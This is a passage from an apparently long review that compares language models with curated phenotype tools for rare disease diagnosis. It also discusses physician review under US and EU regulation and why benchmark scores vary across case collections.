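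The test also provides little evidence that curated tools cover more diseases. It includes 378 diseases, fewer than 5% of those with HPO profiles, with an average of about 14 cases each. The collection could include only diseases for which researchers had already published a case.

The models are also old, dating from late 2023 to early 2025, so the paper compares Exomiser with systems one to three years older than those of late 2026. It is good evidence that Exomiser beat the language models of that period when both worked from lists of terms, but it doesn't show which is better now.

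Exomiser's supporters can argue that the test also put their tool at a disadvantage, because laboratories normally run it with the patient's DNA data. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier result from the 100,000 Genomes Project in which Exomiser, using both phenotype terms and sequence data, ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 patients and in the top ten in 93.6%. All of those patients had received a molecular diagnosis, so the figures exclude people whose disease could not be identified.

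### Earlier results with GPT-4

Papers from 2024 reported accuracies for GPT-4 ranging from under 14% to 90%, mostly because they gave it different tasks. Kim and colleagues asked it to name the gene responsible for the disease. On 276 patients, GPT-4 included the correct gene among ten suggestions in 13.9% of cases and among fifty in 17.0%. The extra forty suggestions added about three percentage points, so when GPT-4 named the right gene, it was usually among the first ten. On the 72 patients for whom a direct comparison was possible, GPT-4 had the gene in its top fifty in 29.5% of cases, compared with 55.3% for Phen2Gene, a curated tool.

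Naming a gene is harder than naming a disease, because one gene can cause several diseases and one disease can have many possible genes. But Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4 also strongly favoured famous genes. FOXG1 appeared in 22% of its top-ten lists, although no patient had a disease caused by it. Even with the most detailed prompt, GPT-4 never named 88 of the 165 genes that did cause a patient's disease. Phen2Gene works from recorded links between genes and features, so a gene can rank highly without being famous.

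RareBench tested how well language models could identify rare diseases. On 2,185 cases covering 421 diseases, GPT-4 ranked the correct disease first in 32.3% and in the top ten in 58.9%. The next best model, GPT-3.5, reached 21.1% and 48.2%. In a smaller comparison on 75 hospital cases, GPT-4 ranked the correct disease first in 45.3% when given the patient's record. Fifty specialists, with four assigned to each case, reached 40.7% from the same records and 44.7% when they could also consult books and the internet.

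The 90% figure comes from much easier questions. For *Evaluating large language models on medical, lay language, and self-reported descriptions*, Flaharty, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote textbook-style questions about 63 genetic conditions, including well-known ones such as cystic fibrosis. Each question listed three to five common symptoms, according to NHGRI's *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions*. GPT-4 got 89–90% right. When patients at a US government research hospital described their own conditions, the best model got 21% right and the worst about 1%.

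Those patients often had extremely rare diseases, but rarity was only part of the difficulty, because accuracy improved when the researchers rewrote questions about the same diseases in the standard format. GPT-4 could recognise a disease from a list of typical features, which is close to what a disease profile contains. It had more trouble when it had to pick those features out of a narrative.

### What a list of terms leaves out

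Supporters of language models object that Reese and colleagues gave the models only HPO terms, leaving out the kind of information the models use best. A hospital record describes the order in which symptoms appeared, how the patient responded to treatment, and what scans showed. Much of this has no HPO term. For example, if a patient takes sildenafil for the lungs, a reader can infer high pressure in the lung arteries, but HPO has no term for the treatment.

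In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 70 billion parameters to produce RareSeek-R1. They used hospital records, medical texts, case reports and synthetic cases, then worked examples of diagnostic reasoning. They tested RareSeek-R1 on 4,306 records from the hospitals that had supplied its training records. It ranked the correct disease first in 68.4% of cases when given the full record, but in 19.2% when given only the HPO terms that a program had extracted from it. Chen and colleagues found a smaller drop for RaDaR, whose top-5 accuracy at its largest test hospital fell from 66.9% to 35.1%.

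Exomiser's top-1 accuracy on RareSeek-R1's test records was only 5.7%. Exomiser depends entirely on the terms it is given, and here one program had translated Chinese notes into English and another had extracted the terms. For 55% of patients, at most one extracted term matched the curated profile of their disease. The researchers then removed the terms that didn't match, which they could do only because they knew the diagnosis. For patients with more than four matching terms, Exomiser's top-5 accuracy rose from 13.4% to 42.7%. RareSeek-R1 reached 73.4% from the same filtered lists, so poor terms explain only part of its lead.

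Still, 68.4% probably overstates RareSeek-R1's accuracy. The records covered only 75 diseases, and some contained genetic results that nearly identified the disease. Given only the chief complaint, the brief statement of why the patient came, the model ranked the correct disease first in 47.5% of cases. A few words can hardly distinguish one rare disease from thousands of others. More likely, the model had learned which rare diseases these hospitals usually see, or some complaints mentioned a diagnosis the patient already had.

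Earlier studies found no advantage for text. In RareBench, GPT-4 did slightly better with terms (52.0%) than with the record (45.3%). Kim and colleagues also got better results from terms, although doctors had prepared them for fewer than half of the patients and software had extracted the rest. Yang and colleagues and the RaDaR team relied on software alone to extract terms, and it gets some wrong. Whether terms work better than text may therefore depend partly on the quality of the terms, and in routine care hardly anyone prepares them by hand. This weakens the case for using curated tools first in an ordinary clinic, but less so in a genetics service whose staff record features carefully before they order sequencing.

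### Newer models on the same cases

Yang and colleagues also tested RareSeek-R1 on the 5,213 cases that Reese and colleagues had used, again with terms only. On its own, it ranked the correct disease first in 21.0% of cases, compared with 27.0% for Exomiser. With access to a knowledge graph, RareSeek-R1 reached 41.4%.

The right comparison for that 41.4% is Exomiser's 27.0% in the same test. Exomiser's 35.5% from Reese and colleagues came from different rules for matching answers. The 8.5-point difference between its two scores shows how much such rules, and other details of how researchers run the tool, can matter.

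Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR scored 48.2% on these cases, the highest of the systems they ran, but that is top-5 accuracy. Comparing it with Exomiser's top-1 score of 35.5% would be unfair, because RaDaR would get five chances to name the right diagnosis and Exomiser only one. Reese and colleagues did not report a top-5 score for Exomiser, but it must lie between its top-3 score of 46.3% and its top-10 score of 58.5%. RaDaR's 48.2% is near the bottom of that range. RaDaR did beat Exomiser in Chen and colleagues' test, under their own marking, but the 48.2% alone doesn't show by how much.

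Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Exomiser the HPO terms for 1,197 public cases from RareBench. GPT-5, a general model with no curated help, ranked the correct disease first in 35.3% of cases, compared with 23.2% for Exomiser. RareSeek-R1 did so in 39.2%. But Exomiser had the correct disease in its top ten almost as often as RareSeek-R1 did (57.5% and 57.7%), so a physician prepared to read ten names would have gained almost nothing from using RareSeek-R1 instead on these patients.

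### Putting curated knowledge and language models together

The knowledge graph that doubled RareSeek-R1's score is a curated resource. It links variants, genes, features and diseases, using data from HPO, OMIM, Orphanet and two databases of genetic variants. For each case, a program looks up the patient's features in the graph, finds the diseases linked to them and uses information content to select the most relevant. The model then receives these entries along with the case. The system that beat Exomiser by 14 points therefore relied on much of the same expert knowledge and, like Exomiser, used information content.

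The benefit was largest when the model also had genetic data. Yang and colleagues tested this on 147 patients who had a full hospital record and an exome. They gave RareSeek-R1 the record itself and gave Exomiser terms extracted from it.

| Top-1 accuracy, 147 patients | Without variants | With variants |
|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 12.9% | 40.8% |
| RareSeek-R1 | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| RareSeek-R1 with knowledge graph | 33.2% | 77.0% |

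The graph added only two points when the model had the record alone, but almost twenty when it also had the variants. A general description of a patient can match hundreds of entries, while a variant points to a particular gene and the few diseases linked to it. Conventional genetic software had already narrowed the variants in this test to those likely to be causing the disease, so the 77.0% also depends on that filtering.

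How a model gets curated information also affects its accuracy. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 the ten HPO-based documents worded most like the question, its accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues instead searched the graph for exact entries, because similar wording can bring up the wrong gene or variant. RareBench used curated knowledge to choose examples, using information content to find three solved cases similar to the new patient and then showing them to the model. For six weaker models, this roughly doubled top-1 accuracy on average.

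Another arrangement leaves the first ranking to the curated tool and uses a language model to reorder the result. *LA-MARRVEL* (Lee, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model with detailed descriptions of the patient's features and of the diseases linked to each candidate gene. This combination placed the correct gene first 12 to 15 percentage points more often than established tools did. But *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models* found that models favoured well-studied genes and that the order of the candidates affected their answers, so a model given Exomiser's list may simply keep its order. In that study, splitting the candidates into small batches improved the results.

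A language model could also help at the start by turning notes into HPO terms for Exomiser, but GPT-4 did this poorly in RareBench. On 87 hospital records, its F1 score, which combines the share of the right terms it found with the share of its terms that were right, was about 25%. It found most of the relevant phrases but often failed to translate them into the standard terms. It shortened "shortness of breath after walking up three flights of stairs" to "shortness of breath", and it also overlooked a low potassium result. Newer models may do better, but an error at this step would affect Exomiser's ranking, and a physician who saw only the final list could not notice it.

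For now, a genetics service could reasonably keep running Exomiser or LIRICAL on carefully recorded terms and sequence data, and give a language model the full notes along with the tool's results. The curated tool provides a ranking that staff can trace, and the model may pick up a clue in the notes that was not recorded as a term. Chen and colleagues also favour integrating the two, even though RaDaR outperformed the curated tools in their hospital tests.

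Yang and colleagues tested RareSeek-R1, combined with a knowledge graph, with nine physicians, who diagnosed 110 patients with rare neurological or metabolic diseases and then reviewed the same cases two weeks later with the system's help. The system alone was right in 58.2% of cases, about as often as the three senior physicians working alone (57.6%). With its help, the senior physicians reached 67.0% and the junior physicians rose from 37.6% to 54.5%, though some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases a second time. The junior physicians still scored below the system alone, so they would have been right more often overall if they had always accepted its first suggestion.

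## Physician review as the main safeguard or as a weak one

Most plans for using language models to diagnose rare diseases leave the decision to a physician. Supporters consider this review the main safeguard, while critics doubt that physicians in ordinary clinics could tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

### The Boston protocol

*LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* (Jaech et al., *NEJM AI*, June 2026) provides the best evidence for relying on review. Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI reanalyzed 376 unsolved cases, many of which had already been through several sets of analysis software and meetings of specialists. They used o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches the literature and reasons at length before it answers, and people decided which of its proposals to accept.

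For each case, the team put together a packet without identifying details. It contained the patient's HPO terms, age and sex, sometimes a clinician's notes, and a table of genetic variants. The table listed each variant's rarity, likely effect on the protein, classification in the public database ClinVar, and signal quality in the patient and any sequenced relatives. An analyst had already filtered out the common variants. Alan Beggs, one of the researchers, says in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that this still leaves several thousand, in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes. The model usually narrowed these to two to six candidates and gave its evidence for each.

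At least two team members then reviewed each candidate under the ACMG/AMP criteria and settled disagreements by consensus. Only variants classed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic counted as diagnoses, and only after a certified laboratory had confirmed them and the family had received the result. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) quotes Catherine Brownstein, who led the work with Beggs: "A human has to review everything that the AI does."

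Reviewers can check a diagnosis even if they have never seen the disease. One patient, Kyra, began to lose strength at the age of nine and needed a ventilator and a wheelchair by 13. She was almost 28 when the team traced her weakness to a variant in the gene HSPB8, which causes a form of myofibrillar myopathy. Only 60 cases have been published, according to a charity cited by ABC News, so hardly any physician could have recognised it from experience. A geneticist can still check whether a variant is rare, likely to damage the protein, and carried by the patient's parents.

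The protocol also makes bold guesses safe to consider. In a child with early psychosis and heart and immune problems, the model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the symptoms and proposed that a piece of the chromosome was missing, although the packet did not list the deletion. Treating this guess as a diagnosis would have been reckless, but it was a good reason to order a test, and whole-genome sequencing later confirmed the deletion.

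Supporters can also argue that checking an idea takes much less work than finding it. Brownstein recalls her disbelief when the model linked a variant in the gene S1PR1 to a patient's vitiligo, a loss of skin colour. She then read the papers behind the suggestion and found the reasoning sound. She says she could have made the connection herself with unlimited time. The team is now studying whether the variant causes the vitiligo.

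### Eighteen diagnoses and an unknown number of false leads

Before using the model on unsolved cases, the team ran it twice on each of a set of cases with known answers. Both runs gave the correct gene and variant in 48 of 51 cases of various kinds, and the correct diagnosis in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. In another 15 cases with long-read genomes (from a newer method that reads longer stretches of DNA), the model identified the right gene every time but found both disease-causing variants in only 12. These scores are probably optimistic, because the team revised the model's instructions after seeing its mistakes on solved cases, such as accepting a variant supported by too few sequence readings.

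On the unsolved cases, the yield varied widely between groups of patients:

| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9–17.6% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8–16.0% |
| Sudden unexpected death in children | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1–3.6% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7–40.5% |
| **All** | **376** | **18** | **4.8%** | **2.9–7.5%** |

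The sudden deaths make up more than half the cases and lower the overall yield, since many of them may have no single-gene cause. Without them, the yield is 16 out of 176, or 9.1%.

Clinicians outside the research team had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the records the team reviewed. The other 11, or 2.9% of cases, were new. The seven still support the model's accuracy, because the team and the outside clinicians reached the same answers independently.

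It is less clear how much of the yield came from the model. Some of the cases were many years old, and in several of them public databases already listed the variant as harmful, so reanalysis with ordinary tools might have solved them too. *Advancing the diagnosis of rare neuromuscular and neurological diseases* describes a European project, Solve-RD, that reanalysed data from 6,004 families with updated software and diagnosed more than 500 patients. Its families may have been easier to diagnose than those in the Boston study, so the two yields can't be compared directly. The Boston study had no comparison group that could separate the model's contribution from the benefit of reanalysis.

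The more serious gap for the safety argument is that the researchers did not measure false leads. OpenAI acknowledges that they also did not measure reviewers' effort, time saved, cost or changes in care. At two to six candidates per case, 376 cases would produce about 750 to 2,260 candidates, or roughly 40 to 125 for each confirmed diagnosis. If two reviewers each spent 15 minutes on every candidate, each confirmed diagnosis would take 21 to 63 hours of their combined time. The true figure could be much lower, because an expert may dismiss many candidates at a glance. It could also be higher, because Brownstein describes sometimes spending several hours on a variant before ruling it out. The model took about six to ten minutes per case.

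The reviewers were also not fully independent of the model, because they could see its confidence scores. The scores were a sensible guide to which candidates to examine first, since in solved cases they had been much higher when the model was right. But a reviewer who sees a high score may look less hard for reasons to reject the model's answer. The argument for the protocol's safety therefore depends mostly on its design, especially the laboratory test, rather than on a measured rate of errors caught.

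This kind of review also doesn't help patients whose disease the model fails to propose. After the study, 358 cases remained unsolved, and nobody knows how many could have been diagnosed from the data.

### Review in American law

American law also relies on professional judgement. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts medical software from regulation as a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or certain patterns of data. It must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

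The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, issued on 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the agency expects to regulate.

In an FDA example that closely resembles a ranked list of rare diseases, software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can avoid device regulation if a professional reviews, revises and finalises the result. The software may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), this is a significant change from 2022, when the FDA expected such software to offer more than one option.

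The FDA treats a file of genetic variants as a "pattern", even after filtering, and applies its medical device rules to software that interprets the file's clinical relevance. A commercial product that worked like the Boston system would therefore probably have to follow those rules, even though geneticists and a laboratory would check its suggestions. A program that ranked diseases from symptoms alone could be exempt, even if its only reviewer were a general physician.

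Language models may also have trouble meeting the expectation in the FDA's guidance that exempt software draw on well-understood and accepted sources, such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed papers. An agentic system can cite such sources, but a model that answers from its training data may be unable to show where a suggestion came from. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects that the guidance largely does not address, so developers have to guess how the agency would judge this.

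The FDA recommends that developers describe their method, data and test results in plain language, including any groups of patients for whom the software is untested or unreliable. For rare diseases, an honest description would have to cover thousands of conditions. But the condition about independent review applies to the software's purpose, so the exemption does not depend on whether the physician reads the description or knows enough to use it.

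The FDA's guidance takes into account that automation bias can lead professionals to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. It links the bias to urgency, and software for urgent decisions cannot meet the review condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with only one article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. Covington points out that the guidance still doesn't define "time-critical".

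A rule about urgency is of little help to most rare disease patients, because physicians can usually take days or weeks over a rare diagnosis outside settings such as neonatal intensive care. They more often lack knowledge of the disease than time, and extra time helps only if they can find and understand reliable information about it.

### Review in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human review of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a developer must supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias that the Act names.

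Article 14 requires human approval of each output before it takes effect in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities can be exempt. The Boston team applied a similar rule to its candidate diagnoses, but European law would not have required it to.

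Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply to diagnostic software. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which include medical devices. Until then, diagnostic software has to meet the EU's existing device regulations.

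The rules may change again before that date. During negotiations over the Omnibus, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for medical devices into the device regulations. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would then keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk duties. The industry association MedTech Europe, which favoured a single set of rules, reports that member states prevailed and kept devices under both laws.

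A separate reform of the device regulations has reopened the question. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of what the European Commission proposed in December 2025. RAPS also reports that, according to Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD, the Commission's proposal would give the device regulations precedence over the AI Act. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that Parliament is due to vote on the reform in December 2026.

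### What an ordinary reviewer lacks

The opposing view is that physician review is a weak safeguard because the physician may know little about the suggested disease. A reviewer improves on the model only by accepting right suggestions more often than wrong ones. In the pooled results of Nguyen and colleagues, 43% of first suggestions were right. A physician who could not tell right from wrong might accept half of each kind. About 57% of the accepted diagnoses would then be wrong, the same share as with no review, and the physician would also have rejected half of the right ones.

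Most physicians are in a better position, since they can at least notice when a suggested disease doesn't fit the patient's age or test results. But a rare disease often resembles other rare diseases, as CTCF-related disorder resembles Cornelia de Lange syndrome, and general knowledge may not be enough to tell them apart. Spichak reports that in a recent study by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, doctors kept trusting an AI's judgement even after new clinical information showed it was wrong.

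Most clinics also lack the staff to copy the Boston protocol. Brownstein once spent six years on a single family, and says there are not enough geneticists in the world to investigate every case that thoroughly. *The undiagnosed rare disease clinic program of Indiana University School of Medicine* calls Indiana a "diagnostic desert", where families may wait years to see a genetics specialist. A model's suggestions would be most welcome in such places, which have the fewest people who could check them.

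A physician with no colleague to consult may turn to the model's own explanation, which is a poor independent check on its answer. Suyash Shringarpure, the OpenAI researcher on the Boston study, says the team wanted a list of evidence that would be "convincing to a person". A clear argument saves time for a geneticist who goes on to check the databases, but it may make a wrong answer more persuasive to a physician who goes no further. The references for a wrong answer may all be genuine, as they often were when DeepRare's first choice was wrong.

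The Boston team could also use a laboratory test that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the model. More than a quarter of the diseases in Orphanet are not genetic, and for some of those the diagnosis depends on a physician's judgement of the combined symptoms, scans and laboratory results. If the model has influenced that judgement, there may be no later test to correct it.

Supporters of physician review point out that a general physician only has to decide whether the model's suggestion justifies a referral or a test, not whether the patient has the disease. That decision is easier, and a mistake can still come to light later. This answers some of the objections to physician review well where specialists are available. Where families already wait years for an appointment, a model that produces many false leads could make the queue longer.

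Critics also worry that physicians may be held responsible for errors they had neither the time nor the knowledge to find. Once a physician has approved a suggestion, the record shows a human decision, and the developer can point out that its instructions told users to check the output. In the United States, software designed so that physicians can independently check its output may not need FDA review before it is sold. The physician's check then replaces an outside evaluation of the product, when the two could have been used together.

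### Stronger checks or more autonomy

People who distrust ordinary review draw two different conclusions. Some want stronger checks, such as Viñas, who calls for protocols that help people think critically and detect AI errors. By contrast, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

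The EU's AI Act makes developers responsible for enabling people to be aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this focus on developers does not adequately address the other causes of the bias, which include how a system is designed and where people use it. A hospital that gives its physicians two minutes per case can undo the effect of an on-screen warning, and a physician who knows about the bias may still be unable to recognise the disease.

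A second reviewer can help a great deal if the two work independently. Of the same 100 suggestions, a single reviewer who accepted 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones would pass about 39 right and 11 wrong. If each diagnosis needed approval from two such reviewers whose mistakes were unrelated, about 35 right and 2 wrong would pass. If both made the same mistakes, perhaps because both had read the same explanation from the model, the second reviewer would add almost nothing. Asking one of them to list possible diagnoses before seeing the model's answer would be an easy way to keep their judgements independent.

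Another proposal would make institutions, rather than individuals, the main check on AI systems. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends an idea from a researcher named Green. An institution would have to justify and evaluate an AI system before using it, subject to democratic review. In a hospital, this could mean testing a model on local patients and publishing its error rate. Physicians would then know how often the model is wrong, but not whether a particular suggestion is wrong.

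The other conclusion is that models should have more autonomy where they outperform their reviewers. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research proposed in "The Robot Doctor Will See You Now", a 2025 *New York Times* essay, that AI handle some cases on its own, because in several studies AI alone had done better than doctors who were using it. Physicians who could see RareLens's output likewise found fewer of the rare diseases than the model did alone.

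Experts can also be wrong about a diagnosis. When the Boston team tested its model on 20 solved cases, the model appeared to get one wrong. The researchers rechecked the case and found that the patient had a second genetic condition, which the model had identified and they had missed. A reviewer who could overrule the model might have discarded that finding.

But the Boston results are also a strong argument against letting a model make the diagnosis. In most of the unsolved cases, none of the model's candidates led to a confirmed answer, and Beggs says that sometimes none of them is right. The team could accept so many failures because nobody treated a candidate as a diagnosis. A model that outscores physicians on cases that all have known answers can still be unsafe for patients when the right response may be that nobody knows the diagnosis.

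The autonomy argument is more persuasive for earlier decisions, such as which patients should see a specialist. The Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario uses an algorithm, ThinkRare, to search health records for children who may have a rare disease. Spichak reports that it has led to 21 new diagnoses. ThinkRare doesn't name a disease, so the specialist who sees the child has no suggested diagnosis to defer to. The hospital plans to add language models that can read doctors' notes and flag more children, each of whom will still need to see a specialist.

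## Whether test scores predict accuracy on real patients

How much physicians need to check a model's suggestions depends on how often the model is wrong, and published accuracy figures vary widely. In the lowest results, a language model finds the right diagnosis for about 10% of patients, while in one of the highest, a system built on GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 82% of cases. To know which figure to expect, a clinic has to look at each test's patients and its rules for marking answers.

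### What the pooled figure means

Nguyen and colleagues screened 564 records from January 2020 to February 2026 and found 15 studies that met their criteria. These contained 19 results on a total of 39,529 cases. The pooled top-1 accuracy was 43.3% (95% confidence interval 35.1% to 51.6%).

That interval describes the uncertainty about the average, and individual results vary much more widely. An estimated 99.6% of the variation between results (the I² statistic) is beyond what chance would produce. A rough calculation from the published spread suggests that another test of the same kind could give a result anywhere from about 10% to 80%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the pooled figure as a summary of very different tests rather than a predictor of real-world performance.

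They also found that language models with additions such as search, expert databases or special training averaged 52.5% accuracy, while models on their own averaged 35.4%. This gap probably overstates the benefit, because both results from the hardest collection of cases came from models on their own. Four papers provide better evidence because they tested a model with and without the additions on the same cases. Accuracy rose every time, by 4.5 to 36 points. Additions seem to help, but a clinic can't tell from these results how much they would help its own patients.

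Accuracy differed most between collections of test cases. Results averaged 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, the public collection that supplied the cases for Reese and colleagues. Some of the RareBench results came from models with added components, which widens the gap. But the best models on their own still scored 32% to 46% on RareBench, compared with 20% to 24% on the Phenopacket Store. This comparison is exploratory because Nguyen and colleagues made it after their planned comparisons had left most of the variation unexplained.

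The choice of cases can determine whether a language model appears to help. Chen (2026), in *CausalOdyssey*, used a language model to reorder a shortlist from a conventional ranking program. Across all cases, top-1 accuracy was 35.3% with the language model and 36.3% without it. But the language model raised accuracy by 16 percentage points on RAMEDIS, a collection of metabolic cases, and lowered it sharply on two collections of case reports. A metabolic clinic and a general genetics clinic could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions about using the system.

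### Why some collections are easier

The table shows how four collections differ, and how often language models without additions ranked the correct disease first in each.

| Collection | Share of diseases that are ultra-rare | Cases per disease | Top-1, models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Rare Disease List | 1.7% | 2.3 | 64.5% |
| RareBench | 29.3% | 3.7 | 14.6–46.0% |
| MAC Medline | 30.1% | 1.0 | 16.2–19.7% |
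| Phenopacket Store | 52.8% | 7.2–8.5 | 15.4–23.6% |

Differences in the share of ultra-rare diseases probably explain part of the difference in accuracy between the collections. Accuracy was about 5.8 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points in that share. The shares are approximate, because Nguyen and colleagues could match only 49% of the diseases in the Phenopacket Store to prevalence data. The 64.5% is also a single result, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 152 Chinese cases that Ao and colleagues used.

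The best models did about twice as well on RareBench as on MAC Medline, even though the two have nearly the same share of ultra-rare diseases, so rarity doesn't fully explain the differences in scores. One other difference is how often the same disease appears. MAC Medline has about one case per disease, while RAMEDIS, which is part of RareBench, has 624 cases of 74 diseases. A model that can recognise one of those diseases may get credit for it many times. DeepRare, the agentic system from Zhao and colleagues, ranked the correct disease first in 73% of RAMEDIS cases but in 29% of cases from a hospital collection with 355 diseases.

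Repeating diseases can't by itself make a test easy. The Phenopacket Store has about as many cases per disease as RAMEDIS, and models' scores on it are among the lowest. But repetition makes any score less certain than it would be if every patient had a different disease. If a model tends to get all the patients with a given disease right or all of them wrong, a test on 624 patients with 74 diseases is closer to a test with 74 questions than to one with 624.

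### Answers that leak into the test

The scores on RareBench may also have been raised by data leakage, which occurs when a model has seen the test cases or their answers in training. Nguyen and colleagues rated 18 of the 19 results at high risk of leakage. The exception was the result on MAC Medline, which consists of case reports published after 2022.

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much memorised cases raise scores by comparing results on older and newer case reports. The researchers turned each report into a series of multiple-choice questions that follow the patient from first assessment to long-term care. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, and nearly 10 points lower on later cases. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to memorised cases and partly to medical knowledge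 that had changed since the cutoff. Many of the questions were about treatment and follow-up, so the size of the drop can't be applied directly to diagnostic scores.

A model can also benefit from training on other patients with the same disease. This is legitimate, but the resulting score applies only to diseases included in that training. Nguyen and colleagues cite MINT, a small, specially trained model. In outside cases, it ranked the correct disease first 47.6% of the time if its training had included that disease and 7.0% of the time if it had not. On the diseases absent from MINT's training, a model that could look up information reached 13.8%. A physician who didn't know which diseases MINT's training had covered could learn little from its average score.

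A patient's record sometimes reveals the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues cut off RaDaR's hospital records before the first mention of the diagnosis, but the remaining text could still contain clues that were there only because a physician already suspected the disease, such as an unusual test or a drug with few other uses.

Test scores depend heavily on where the case record stops. RaDaR's top-5 accuracy was 42.5% on published case reports that ended before any decisive diagnostic test and 70.3% on reports that continued up to the final diagnosis. Both are legitimate tests, since a physician may want help at either point, but a clinic that plans to use a model at the first visit should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure.

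### Disagreement about what is correct

Two researchers can score the same answer differently. Reese and colleagues describe a patient whose final diagnosis was a *Staphylococcus aureus* infection of the blood and a vascular graft. GPT-4's fourth suggestion was an infection of the aortic valve. That is close enough that a physician might have looked for bacteria in the blood, but it names a different site and doesn't identify the bacterium. A lenient scorer could count it as correct and a strict one as wrong. Such cases help to explain why two scorers agreed on only 66% of scores in an earlier study.

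Scoring rules can differ even within a paper. When Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on published case reports, they counted a broader disease category as correct if it contained fewer than ten specific disorders. For hospital patients, they accepted only the exact disease or a synonym. Because the hospital standard was stricter, the two sets of scores alone don't show how much harder the hospital patients were to diagnose.

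A language model often marks the answers, but this may be less of a problem than the choice of marking rule. In the original test of the case reports, GPT-4o's marks agreed with two clinicians' marks about as well as the clinicians' marks agreed with each other.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that some researchers also make the task easier by giving the model a list of possible diseases to choose from. A physician with an undiagnosed patient has no such list and must think of the right disease among thousands, which is much harder than picking it from 100 names.

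### Tests on real records

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o has been tested on a large set of published cases and a smaller set of real patients. For the test on published cases, Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues took 4,917 cases of 360 genetic diseases from the Phenopacket Store (*Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, 2025). They described each patient in ten languages, using translated HPO terms and a standard template.

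GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.6% in nine other languages, including Chinese, Czech and Turkish. Language therefore explains little of the variation in published accuracy, at least when the model receives a short list of standard terms. Results might differ for real notes, which contain local abbreviations and phrasing. Chimirri and colleagues also warn that some of the published cases were probably in GPT-4o's training data, so it might be less accurate on new patients.

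*Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) used 90 real patients whom the network had eventually diagnosed at Vanderbilt. Half had waited at least 7.6 years for a diagnosis. GPT-4o received each patient's intake summary, which Vanderbilt University Medical Center says covers clinical history, family history and earlier evaluations. The model listed genetic and non-genetic diagnoses separately. Two physicians scored the lists without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

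GPT-4o's lists included the exact diagnosis for 13.3% of these patients, while its lists for the published cases in English included the correct disease 31.2% of the time. Part of the difference comes from the marking. Chimirri and colleagues treated genetic subtypes of a disease as equivalent, whereas Shyr and colleagues required the exact subtype for their main result. When Shyr and colleagues also counted lists with the right condition but the wrong subtype, their figure rose from 13.3% to 23.3%. The fairer comparison is therefore between 31.2% and 23.3%, which means GPT-4o still did worse on the real patients, but by a much smaller margin.

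The network's physicians had identified 5.6% of the diagnoses through clinical review, equivalent to 5 of the 90 patients. The comparison somewhat favours the model because it got credit for a correct disease anywhere on two lists, while the physicians' figure counts only diagnoses they made. The significance test also treated 5.6% as exact, although it is based on only a few patients.

Newer models also do worse on the network's patients. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* describes tests of the liteOdyssey system on both kinds of case.

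| Top-1 accuracy | 1,243 published cases | 515 network patients |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 26.5% | 16.7% |
| With procedure and databases | 59.3% | 20.4% |
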